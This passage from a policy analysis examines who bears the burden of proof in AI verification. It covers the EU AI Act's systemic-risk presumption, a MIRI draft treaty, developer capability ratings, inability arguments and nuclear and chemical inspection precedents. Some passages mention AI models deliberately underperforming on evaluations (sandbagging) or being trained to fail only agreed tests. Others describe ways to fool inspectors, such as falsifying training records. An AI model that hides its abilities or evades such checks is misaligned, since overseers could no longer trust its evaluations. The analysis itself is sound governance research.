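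The provider must meet its duties while the Commission considers its arguments. The duties end when the Commission tells the provider it has accepted the arguments, but if it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The duties include testing the model for dangerous behaviour, reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. The provider can still sell the model. A wrong presumption therefore means some unnecessary testing and paperwork for a company, so F, the cost of a false accusation, is small and a low threshold is easy to defend. The same presumption would need much better evidence if the consequence were a ban.

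Rebuttal is also easier under the EU's AI Act than it would be under a treaty. A provider only has to show that its model trails the leaders, which it can do by comparing test scores. It doesn't need an upper bound on what its model could ever do. Under a treaty with a fixed ceiling, trailing the leaders wouldn't be enough, because a model that can help terrorists make a biological weapon is dangerous even if ten other models are better at it. The weakness of the EU's relative test is that a model can leave the systemic-risk category as other models improve, even if its own abilities haven't changed. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act institutionalises uncertainty about systemic risk, rather than resolving it, by turning the concept into a flexible legal category.

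The compute threshold is also becoming outdated. According to a commentary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, it caught a handful of models when the Act passed but may catch hundreds within a few years. If 200 models exceeded it and only ten matched the frontier, the presumption would be wrong for the other 190. The commentary recommends raising the threshold or giving companies a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption. Article 51 already requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if it finds equivalent capabilities. A company with a designated model can ask for a reassessment only after six months, and only for new reasons.

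No provider appears to have publicly contested the presumption. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the arguments of companies that tried to keep their models off it, so the only public sign of a successful rebuttal might be a model's absence from the list.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines only on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Amendments delayed other parts of the AI Act but not its duties on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

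The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that one set of requests concerned safety, security and independent testing, and that the Commission did not name the recipients. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, adds that companies with systemic-risk models were also asked about their additional duties. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that a request is not a finding of breach.

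If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself. The unit that would do this had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), though a panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). The presumption has applied since August 2025, but there has been no public test of its hardest step, judging a contested claim that a model lacks a capability.

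### Switching off what inspectors cannot verify

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, believe that artificial superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, would ban large training runs and create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to enforce the ban. States would gather their AI chips in declared facilities, where the agency would monitor them.

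Article VII of *If Anyone Builds It* covers how inspectors would check what the chips are doing. They could use cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, devices on the chips, and the operator's declarations, which they could check by rerunning a declared job at an ISIA facility. If the agency decides that these methods "cannot provide sufficient assurance" that the hardware is free of prohibited work, the hardware "must be powered off". Inspectors or other approved methods would then continually confirm that it stays off.

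The verifier's own uncertainty triggers the presumption here, so it can apply to a state that has done nothing suspicious. To rebut it, the state must make its computing easier to inspect. The state doesn't have to prove that a model lacks an ability, because the rule concerns how the chips are used. Switching off the chips also makes verification easier, since inspectors can confirm that a chip has no power far more readily than they can confirm that it isn't training a forbidden model.

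Suppose an operator declares that its chips only answer customers' questions with an existing model. Inspectors rerun a sample of the work and get matching results, but they can't rule out that some of the chips train a new model at night. ISIA could limit how fast the chips exchange data, which the draft lists as a way to distinguish permitted use from training. If doubts remained, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The article doesn't require ISIA to try limiting data exchange before requiring a shutdown, and it gives no figure for "sufficient" assurance.

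A mistake would cost much more than under the EU rule. The draft puts the price of 16 leading chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 of them would cost about $3.1 billion. If they last five years, each day they sit idle wastes about $1.7 million, before counting the services their users lose. But the operator can switch the chips back on once inspectors have a better method, which gives states and companies a reason to pay for one.

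Similar defaults appear throughout the draft. ISIA would assume that unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits aims at superintelligence. Broken chips would count as working until ISIA certified their destruction. Factories that ISIA couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and sales of chips to states outside the treaty would face a presumption of denial. One default favours the developer. If a state reported a medium-sized training run and ISIA didn't respond within 30 days, the run would count as approved. But ISIA could extend this period without limit, and the state could only appeal. ISIA could also refuse a run solely because its staff weren't given enough access to the training data.

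*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a fuller version of the proposal, gives the reasons for accepting these drawbacks. It says that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable and that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so it suggests limits below the scale of many models already in use. In terms of the threshold formula, it treats a missed violation as so harmful that even a small probability justifies action. A government that thinks extinction much less likely could accept every technical fact in the report and still reject Article VII.

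Scher and colleagues themselves list the drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI, some risk of helping authoritarian governments, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information, and costs to industry and markets. They also say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Article VII covers only chips that inspectors know about. For hidden chips, the draft has other tools, including intelligence gathering and challenge inspections. These put the burden of proof back on whoever suspects a violation, because ISIA's Executive Council needs credible information before it can approve an inspection.

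### When a developer cannot rule it out

Several AI developers publish policies that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Under these policies, developers test each new model for those capabilities. When results have been unclear, companies have in some prominent cases treated the model as if it had the capability.

Anthropic applied this presumption to its own model in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Its policy required them for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 could do so, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It tightened security against theft of the model's weights and added filters against weapons-related misuse. It did rule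 out the need for the next level of safeguards for Opus 4, and the need for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time.

OpenAI's policy has two main ratings, High and Critical. In July 2025 the company treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same for GPT-5 the following month. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, also as a precaution.

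On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It thus presumed the capability and had controls in place while it was still unsure. On 1 September, 25 days later, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. Two days after that, it began releasing the model, with the full cyber capabilities limited to a small group of testers.

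The presumption turned out to be right for Astra, but one case is little evidence of how often such presumptions are wrong. A company that has already paid for safeguards has little reason to spend more on showing that it didn't need them, so the public will never learn whether most precautionary ratings were correct. The company also chooses the tests, judges the results, bears the cost of its own caution and can rewrite its policy. Rival states bound by a treaty would have none of this freedom, and a government would gain much less from admitting that it cannot rule out a capability if its rivals could use the admission to impose restrictions.

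### What an inability argument has to establish

An inability argument is the usual way to rebut a presumption of capability. It can form part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer first lists the ways the model could cause unacceptable harm, such as helping an unskilled attacker. From each, it derives proxy tasks, which stand in for the real attack and can be run safely as tests. It then specifies the test conditions and connects the results to the main claim.

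If a proxy task is easier than the real attack, a model that fails it can't carry out the attack, provided that the test drew out the model's best performance. A model that passes may still be unable to carry out the attack, so a pass leaves the developer unable to rule the capability in or out. As models improve, they pass more of the easy proxies, and the developer has to build harder ones, which take longer to run and look more like the real attack.

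Even if a model fails every attempt at the proxy tasks, its true success rate may be above zero. If it fails 50 independent attempts, the standard 95 per cent upper limit on its success rate p solves (1 − p)^50 = 0.05, which gives about 5.8 per cent. An attacker could try more often, and at that rate the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.05², or 99.75 per cent. To show with the same confidence that 100 tries have at most a 1 per cent chance of success, the evaluator would need about 30,000 failures in a row. Repeated failures by the same model are also rarely independent, and all of them may share a flaw such as a poor prompt, so the evidence is weaker than the calculation suggests.

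The argument lapses when any of its premises stops being true. The model may pass a harder version of a proxy task, or a new prompt, tool or round of training may change what it can do. If the weights leak, outsiders can train the model too, which makes the developer's restrictions on training irrelevant. The argument also lapses if evaluators find that the model had been deliberately underperforming, which casts doubt on all its earlier failures.

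Changes outside the model can also undermine an inability argument. Such an argument about cyberattacks depends on a certain level of defence, and one about biological weapons depends on certain materials and skills remaining hard to get. If a laboratory service starts selling the missing step, an unchanged model may become dangerous.

### Why put the burden on the prover?

The main argument for this default is that the state that bears the burden of proof also has the information. It knows how it trained its models, how they scored on tests and how it used its chips, while its rival knows only what inspectors and spies can find. If a verifier must prove a violation, denied access and missing records help the accused state, whereas under this default they count against it.

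Economists make a related argument about disclosure. If honest parties can easily show that they are honest, the best of them do so first. The verifier then becomes more suspicious of those that stay silent, so the next-best disclose as well, until mainly violators remain. Suppose 95 of 100 states comply and five do not. If 90 of the compliant states open their sites, the other ten are five compliant states and five violators. A state that refuses access then has a 50 per cent chance of being a violator, up from 5 per cent before any state opened its sites.

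This depends on disclosure being easy for honest states. If military secrecy leads 45 of them to refuse, the five violators are among 50 refusers, and the probability that a given refuser is a violator is only 10 per cent. A verifier that requires 30 per cent before acting could presume a violation in the first case but not in this one. So before a treaty lets verifiers draw conclusions from refusals, its parties should develop inspection methods that honest states can tolerate.

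The presumption also makes the accuser's case easier to prove. A government that must prove a violation may have to reveal a spy or a surveillance method. Under the presumption, it only has to show that its rival exceeded an agreed compute threshold. The restrictions also apply from the start, so a dispute doesn't delay them. Both advantages depend on inspectors being able to reliably observe whatever triggers the presumption.

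### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that the burden may be impossible to meet, which would turn the presumption into a ban on whatever triggers it. The treaty could ask for less by specifying the tests, the tools, the hours of effort and the number of attempts, and accepting that a state has met its burden if its model fails all the tests. Honest states could then comply, but a state would have proved only that its model failed the agreed tests, and it could train a model to fail only those tests.

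Another reply is to accept the ban. MIRI's draft prohibits training above a fixed scale whatever the resulting model can do, so nobody has to prove that a model lacks a capability. This is more honest than a presumption that is rebuttable only in name, because states can see before signing what they are giving up. The ban also rules out systems that would have turned out to be harmless.

A state may also have to expose secrets to rebut the presumption. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a state that reports a medium-sized training run must hand over all the training code and an estimate of the run's size, give ISIA staff supervised access to the data, and provide copies of the model on request. The draft requires access logs and protection against copying, and limits what ISIA may share about declared runs. But the code and data are what a competitor would most like to steal, and an agency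 with copies of many models would be a target for intelligence services. The best available response is to limit what inspectors see, for example by rerunning samples of a declared workload in a facility that both sides trust. This works better for checking how a state used its chips than for judging what a model could do, because a serious search for hidden abilities requires full access to the model.

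A state that proves it lacks a capability also shows its rivals how weak it is. Some governments may consider that worse than being suspected, and Iraq's government is often said to have made this choice before 2003 with Iran in mind. Sending the results only to a neutral body would reduce this problem, provided that the body doesn't leak them.

Weak states may bear burdens meant for strong ones. Most of the expense of an inability argument, such as specialist evaluators and secure facilities, doesn't shrink with the size of the country, so it is hardest to meet for those with the fewest models. A weak state may fail to rebut the presumption simply because it has no laboratory that can run the tests. Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed computing threshold catches weaker actors over time, as the EU's may soon do. A state that stays outside MIRI's treaty would lose access to AI chips whether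 or not it could build anything dangerous with them.

Treaty drafters could respond by setting a high threshold for the presumption, exempting small projects and paying for shared testing centres. MIRI's draft exempts small training runs and would have ISIA adjust its checks to how likely a facility is to be used for AI. But exemptions become riskier as dangerous capabilities become cheaper to develop. Funding weak states' tests avoids this risk because it lowers the cost of complying without exempting anyone from the check.

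Finally, proof becomes outdated as methods improve. Under the EU rule, the Commission requires a new notification if the facts behind an accepted rebuttal change substantially. Under a treaty, the change could come from outside the state, for example if researchers in another country publish a technique that makes every existing model more capable.

Putting expiry dates on inspectors' findings would help. Suppose inspectors find that a model's effective capability would have to grow eightfold to reach the ceiling, and that better methods double it each year. The finding would then be good for at most three years, or 18 months if progress sped up to a doubling every six months. These figures assume that capability can be measured on a single scale and that progress is smooth, and neither assumption is safe. A cautious treaty would set the expiry date well before the calculated limit and reopen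 the question whenever someone published a major new technique. Honest states would then have to prove their inability more often.

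## What if declared limits are accepted and inspectors can check them?

Under a milder default, each state declares its own limits, and the other parties accept the declaration until someone finds a specific fact that contradicts it. A declaration might list the state's large data centres, the chips in them, the training runs on those chips and the test scores of the resulting models. The verifier bears the burden of proof, but the treaty also gives it a right to inspect. This makes lying harder, because a false declaration has to be consistent with whichever records, machines and staff the inspectors choose.

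General suspicion does not overturn a declaration under this rule. Suppose a state declares 10,000 chips in a building. Those chips and their cooling would draw about 14 megawatts, but the building draws 20. The inspectors have found a contradiction, and the state must explain it. The explanation may be innocent, such as a hall of ordinary servers that nobody thought to list.

Nuclear inspectors have worked roughly this way since the 1970s, and in 1991 they discovered how much it could miss.

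### What nuclear inspectors missed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn their nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, these countries must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. Each country declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras.

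*IAEA Safeguards*, by Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, explains that four numbers governed IAEA inspections before 1991: the quantity of material that mattered, the time allowed for detecting its removal, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. For plutonium the quantity was 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a first bomb. Inspectors could use these numbers because they knew how much material each state had declared, but they could not calculate the probability of detecting material they didn't know about.

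After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme in Iraq. It had gone "virtually undetected" despite annual inspections of Iraq's declared facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. In its public statement for that year, the IAEA admitted that it could miss violations, particularly at undeclared sites.

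The agency distinguishes between correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. An AI declaration can be incorrect because it misdescribes a model, or incomplete because it omits a hidden one.

Laura Rockwood, who spent 28 years in the IAEA's legal office, says inspectors had concentrated on the correctness of states' declarations out of habit. In the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, she points out that the standard agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material, and that its drafters rejected a proposal to limit inspection to what the state reported. The IAEA's governing board confirmed this reading in the early 1990s. In 1995 it called for "credible assurance" that states had no undeclared nuclear activities (quoted in an IAEA presentation).

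Some states replied that nobody can prove a negative. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, conceded that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance, but he thought the agency could still look for signs of undeclared work and draw a conclusion if it found none. Other critics accept that inspectors may follow up a sign of hidden activity but deny that they may go looking for one. Blix compared inspectors who may not search to a man who looks for his lost key under a street lamp because it is easier to see there. This dispute matters a great deal if declared limits are accepted until a specific inconsistency is found, because inspectors who may not search will seldom find one.

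### The broader conclusion

The agency could adopt some remedies under its existing agreements, such as satellite imagery and swabs that pick up microscopic traces of nuclear material. Others required new legal authority, according to the IAEA's account of the reforms, so in May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for an extra agreement that each state can choose whether to sign. A state that signs must give information about its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and about the sensitive equipment it makes and exports. Inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes 2, and may take samples at other locations, according to an IAEA summary.

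For a state with both agreements, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* lists the conditions. The agency must have done enough inspection work, evaluated all the relevant information it has about the state, and dealt with any anomalies and inconsistencies. It must also have found no indication that the state diverted declared material, produced undeclared material at declared sites, or had undeclared material or activities anywhere else. If it is still evaluating that last point, it draws a narrower conclusion, that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities.

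So the agency moves from "we found no indication" to a positive statement about the whole country. The reliability of that statement depends on how thoroughly the agency looked. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, took nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

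The IAEA first reported the broader conclusion for two states, in its report for 1999. The number reached 74 at the end of 2022, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024). For 2024 the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, or about 41 per cent. The figure was again 75 for 2025, according to Elbalad News, an Egyptian site. Another 63 states had an Additional Protocol in force but received only the narrower conclusion. A state can lose the broader conclusion, as one did for 2019, according to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020).

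Nobody accuses the 63 states of anything, and they keep their reactors and their rights under the treaty while the agency goes on evaluating them, sometimes for many years. A state that gets the broader conclusion can expect fewer inspections. Rockwood's article for the Arms Control Association gives the example of a power reactor that inspectors might visit once a year instead of four times if they were sure that the state had no hidden plant for extracting plutonium. The prospect of fewer inspections gives a state a reason to help prove its compliance, but failing to do so does not make it a violator. An AI treaty could likewise offer lighter checks to states that give inspectors enough access to reach a conclusion about the whole country.

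The IAEA's broader conclusion does not concern capability. The agency has long drawn it for Japan, which owns tonnes of separated plutonium and has the engineers to build a bomb if it chose to. An AI equivalent would be a finding that there were no undeclared large training runs, which would leave open what the declared models could do.

AI inspectors would also have less to find than nuclear inspectors. A uranium enrichment plant sheds particles that a swab may pick up years later. A training run uses electricity and gives off heat while it lasts, but afterwards leaves little except a file that fits on a few disks. An equally thorough search that found nothing would therefore be weaker evidence of compliance.

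### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also relies on declarations. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects declared plants. A member state may also request a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse.

The request goes to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council. The council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of all its members (31 votes) agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. Otherwise, the inspection goes ahead. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, which is not yet in force, instead requires 30 votes in favour of an inspection from a council of 51, so a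 divided council would prevent one.

The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. Within 12 hours of their arrival, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. It can dispute the boundary of the area the accuser asked to see, but must provide access within 108 hours. The inspectors then have up to 84 hours on the site unless the state agrees to more.

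The convention protects unrelated secrets through managed access. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or ask the inspectors to choose a random sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern in some other way. It must also make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. If the vote does not block a request, part of the burden of proof therefore shifts from the accuser to the accused.

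No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. For years the United States has accused Russia of keeping a chemical weapons programme, but it hasn't asked for an inspection. When Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, it instead asked the OPCW to analyse samples from the scene. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) argues that states don't invoke such inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. That is probably only part of the reason. An accuser may have to reveal how it knows about a site, and it invites a counter-request. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to be cleared, even if several days' warning left them little chance of finding anything. If the council judges a request abusive, it can also consider making the accuser pay for the inspection.

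The right to request an inspection may still deter some violations. The record can't show whether it does, because there would be no requests if every state complied or if none dared to accuse another.

A challenge inspection for AI would mainly address a state's claim that it has no undeclared project. The timetable used for chemical weapons inspections would not suit AI. Recording vehicles at the gate makes it harder to remove drums of nerve agent, but an operator can copy a model's weights over a network cable and wipe the originals within hours. Inspectors would want the operator to preserve its logs and storage from the moment of notice, and would need a way to confirm that it had. Chips are much harder to move, so inspectors who arrive days later can still establish that an undeclared data centre exists.

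### Re-running declared work

A training run changes a model's weights in many small steps. If the operator saves copies of the weights along the way, with the data it used between them, inspectors can pick some of the intervals, repeat the training on machines they trust and compare the results with the saved copies.

Suppose a declared run has 1,000 intervals and the operator has falsified ten of them. Inspectors who re-run 50 at random have about a 40 per cent chance of picking at least one false interval. If the operator has falsified 100, the chance is above 99 per cent. Inspectors would need to re-run about 260 intervals, or a quarter of the run, to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the smaller fraud. Sampling therefore takes much more computation to catch a small fraud than a large one. Inspectors also have to tolerate minor discrepancies, because chips do not always repeat a calculation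 exactly. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data built to fool partial re-runs among the unsolved problems.

Re-running addresses the claim about declared models by assuring inspectors that the model they are testing came from the declared training run and is not a weaker decoy supplied by the state. It does not give an upper bound on what that model can do.

A chip inventory addresses the other claim, that the state has no undeclared project, by limiting how large such a project could be. If the inventory starts at the factory, it also shows whether chips are missing.

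### The six layers

Baker and colleagues combine such methods into six layers of verification, three involving hardware and three involving people. They draw on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, and they consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Layer | What inspectors get | Main weakness | Where it could reveal a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | A log of what each chip computed | Unsolved security problems, including suppliers that one side distrusts | Known chips |
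| Network taps | The data that chips exchange, to compare with the declaration | Both sides must vet the devices, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Known chips |
| Sensors such as power meters | An estimate of total computing, to compare with declared and re-run work | Probably needs separate, trusted machines for the analysis | Known chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Known chips and hidden projects |
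| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully | Known chips and hidden projects |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources and hacked systems | Hard for other countries to check | Known chips and hidden projects |

Baker and colleagues intend each complete layer to be enough to verify compliance by itself. For the hardware layers, that depends on a reliable register of chips, because inspectors can't install power meters in buildings they don't know about.

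States could start using the three layers that rely on people soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the hardware layers until researchers have made substantial progress. Whistleblowers and spies can also help check the claim about declared models. If a company tells inspectors that its model fails a test for a dangerous capability, an employee may know of an internal version that passed. That pass would set a lower bound on the model's capability, which is the kind of evidence that overturns a declaration.

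The layers may not fail independently. If each of the three personnel layers had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a hidden project and they failed independently, together they would expose it about 66 per cent of the time. But a project with a small, loyal and well-paid staff can defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, which would bring the combined chance closer to that of two layers, about 51 per cent.

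### Inspections without an accuser

MIRI's proposal uses challenge inspections mainly to find hidden chips, which helps check a state's claim that it has no undeclared project. In the version by Scher and colleagues, states may not train models with more than 10^24 operations, and they need approval and monitoring for anything above 10^22. Nobody may keep more than 16 leading chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring and whistleblowers are other ways to find chips that break this rule.

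Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council must approve such an inspection, and it would start with only two members, the United States and China. If both have to agree, either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by excluding the accused state from the vote and letting the inspection proceed unless a large majority objects. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by supporting each power's independent monitoring of the other, but if an intelligence service finds a suspicious building, inspectors would still need permission to enter it.

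Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that anomalies in monitoring data should automatically trigger inspections, so that no government would have to accuse another. A monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with whatever data companies volunteer. They model the network partly on the 337 monitoring facilities built to detect nuclear tests. States could still request inspections, and inspectors would also make routine visits to the most important facilities.

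Andersson Sundén and colleagues developed their proposal at a two-day research event in April 2026, using a database of 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties. The data supports part of the proposal, since institutional inspectors, who work for an international body, used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by states to check each other. It can't show that automatic triggers would work, because the proposal is meant to avoid a failure of the older system. The proposal leaves calibrating the triggers to later work.

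Automatic inspection triggers would be practical only if they rarely raised false alarms. A network that took monthly readings from 2,000 data centres would collect 24,000 readings a year. With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, it would order 24 unnecessary inspections a year. At one in a hundred it would order 240, and governments would soon look for ways to ignore them. But a false alarm from an automatic system does less damage than a false accusation by a rival, so F, the harm from a false accusation, is smaller and a treaty can tolerate more false alarms. The triggers would mostly help with undeclared projects, by detecting unexplained power use or missing chips. They would provide very little information about the abilities of a declared model.

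Staffing is another difficulty, because an AI inspectorate would be competing with leading AI companies for the same engineers. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at those companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Evaluators who stay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different form of access in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. Companies would let third-party evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would match it.

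Arms control has a precedent for resident inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They only had to determine whether a truck carried a banned missile. An evaluator stationed inside an AI company would have the much harder job of judging what a model can do, but would have more evidence than a visiting evaluator. The evaluator could see each version of a model as it changed and find out how much effort the company put into its tests. With full access, the evaluator could also train the model further, which was the only method that reliably recovered hidden abilities in the UK sandbagging audit.

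Embedded evaluators can therefore check the claim that declared models lack a capability better than occasional visits can. They might also notice an undisclosed project in the same company, but they could not detect one at another company or in a government laboratory, so most of the claim about undeclared projects remains unchecked.

Nobody yet knows how well this will work, since the commitments are voluntary and only weeks old. Much depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators, whether they may publish what they find, and whether the company can send them away. A treaty would raise the harder question of whether a government would let people who answer to its rival, or even to an international body, work inside its most valuable laboratories.

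### Why an honest state may refuse

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this problem explains why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough for other states to be sure that a state complies, but not so much that it threatens that state's security. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn where its defences are weak. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements, and the states keep arming even though each would prefer a limit. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

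Under the compliance condition, the two requirements can be impossible to meet together. With a penalty of 4 and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the detection rate must be 24 per cent to deter a state that would gain 1 from cheating, and 73 per cent to deter one that would gain 10. Suppose the agreement is worth 1 to a compliant state, before counting what inspectors might learn about that state. The figures below are invented.

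| What inspectors may do | Detection rate | Security cost to the inspected state |
|---|---|---|
| Read the state's records | 15% | 0.1 |
| Also re-run declared work | 40% | 0.3 |
| Also enter any site and test any model | 80% | 2 |

If cheating would bring a gain of 1, re-running declared work is enough to deter it, and the state accepts a security loss of 0.3 for an agreement worth 1. If the gain is 10, only full access deters cheating. The security loss is then 2, so the state refuses, although it would have kept the agreement. The state would accept if better technology let inspectors get the same results with a security loss of 0.8.

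AI is probably one of the harder cases for this trade-off. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas an inspector at a missile factory can't take a missile home. The same data centre may also serve both hospitals and the air force. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is spread widely through both the armed forces and the economy. AI has both features.

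Nuclear inspection has avoided part of the problem by excluding some activities. The United States already has nuclear weapons, and its Additional Protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance. The US government also decides when managed access applies, according to NTI (2021), an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. An AI treaty with the same exclusion would exempt the military and intelligence projects that rivals worry about most.

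The security risk of an inspection also depends on who or what carries it out. A state may accept a neutral inspector where it would refuse one from a rival, and it may accept a sealed device that reports only whether a computation matches the declaration. Baker and colleagues therefore strongly emphasize methods that keep models, data and code confidential. These methods help much less with testing for a model's hidden abilities, so the trade-off remains severe there.

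### What a refusal shows

North Korea is the clearest case of a state that refused inspection because it had something to hide. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that its plutonium declaration did not match their samples. Early in 1993 the agency asked to see two more sites, which it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste, and its board called access "essential and urgent". North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the board found that North Korea was breaking its safeguards agreement and that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted. Under the standard agreement, the board can report a state to the UN Security Council for that failure of verification alone, so the agency didn't have to prove that a bomb programme existed. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

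Iraq, by contrast, obstructed inspectors for years and turned out after the 2003 invasion to have no such weapons.

Iran's refusal is harder to interpret. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, its parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency's director general told its board that a national law cannot change Iran's obligations to the agency (IAEA 2025). Inspectors have not been able to check the fate of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since then. Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* reports that in June 2026 the agency called this a "proliferation concern", while acknowledging that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation. In another IAEA statement, the director general said the agency cannot provide assurance that the programme is exclusively peaceful "unless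 and until" Iran helps to resolve the open questions. He did not say that Iran was building a bomb. Other governments decide what to conclude from the lack of assurance.

A refusal is weak evidence of a violation if many honest states would refuse too. Managed access makes a refusal stronger evidence because it leaves fewer honest states with a reason to refuse. But it may also let violators hide more, so that some of them admit the inspectors. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a state is violating the treaty, and that 90 per cent of violators and 30 per cent of honest states would refuse an ordinary inspection. A refusal then raises the chance of a violation to about 14 per cent. If managed access cuts the refusal rates to 45 per cent for violators and 3 per cent for honest states, a refusal raises it to about 44 per cent.

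A treaty also has to decide what a refusal costs, whatever it proves. Let R be the penalty for refusing. A violator that refuses keeps its gain G and pays R. If it admits the inspectors, it keeps G only when they miss the violation, and otherwise pays the penalty S. Refusing is no better for it than admitting them when:

R ≥ d × (G + S)

With a gain of 1, a penalty of 4 for a proven violation and a detection rate of 60 per cent, the penalty for refusal, R, has to be at least 3. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, R has to be at least 4, as high as the penalty for a violation. Better inspections require a higher penalty for refusal because a violator who lets inspectors in is more likely to be caught.

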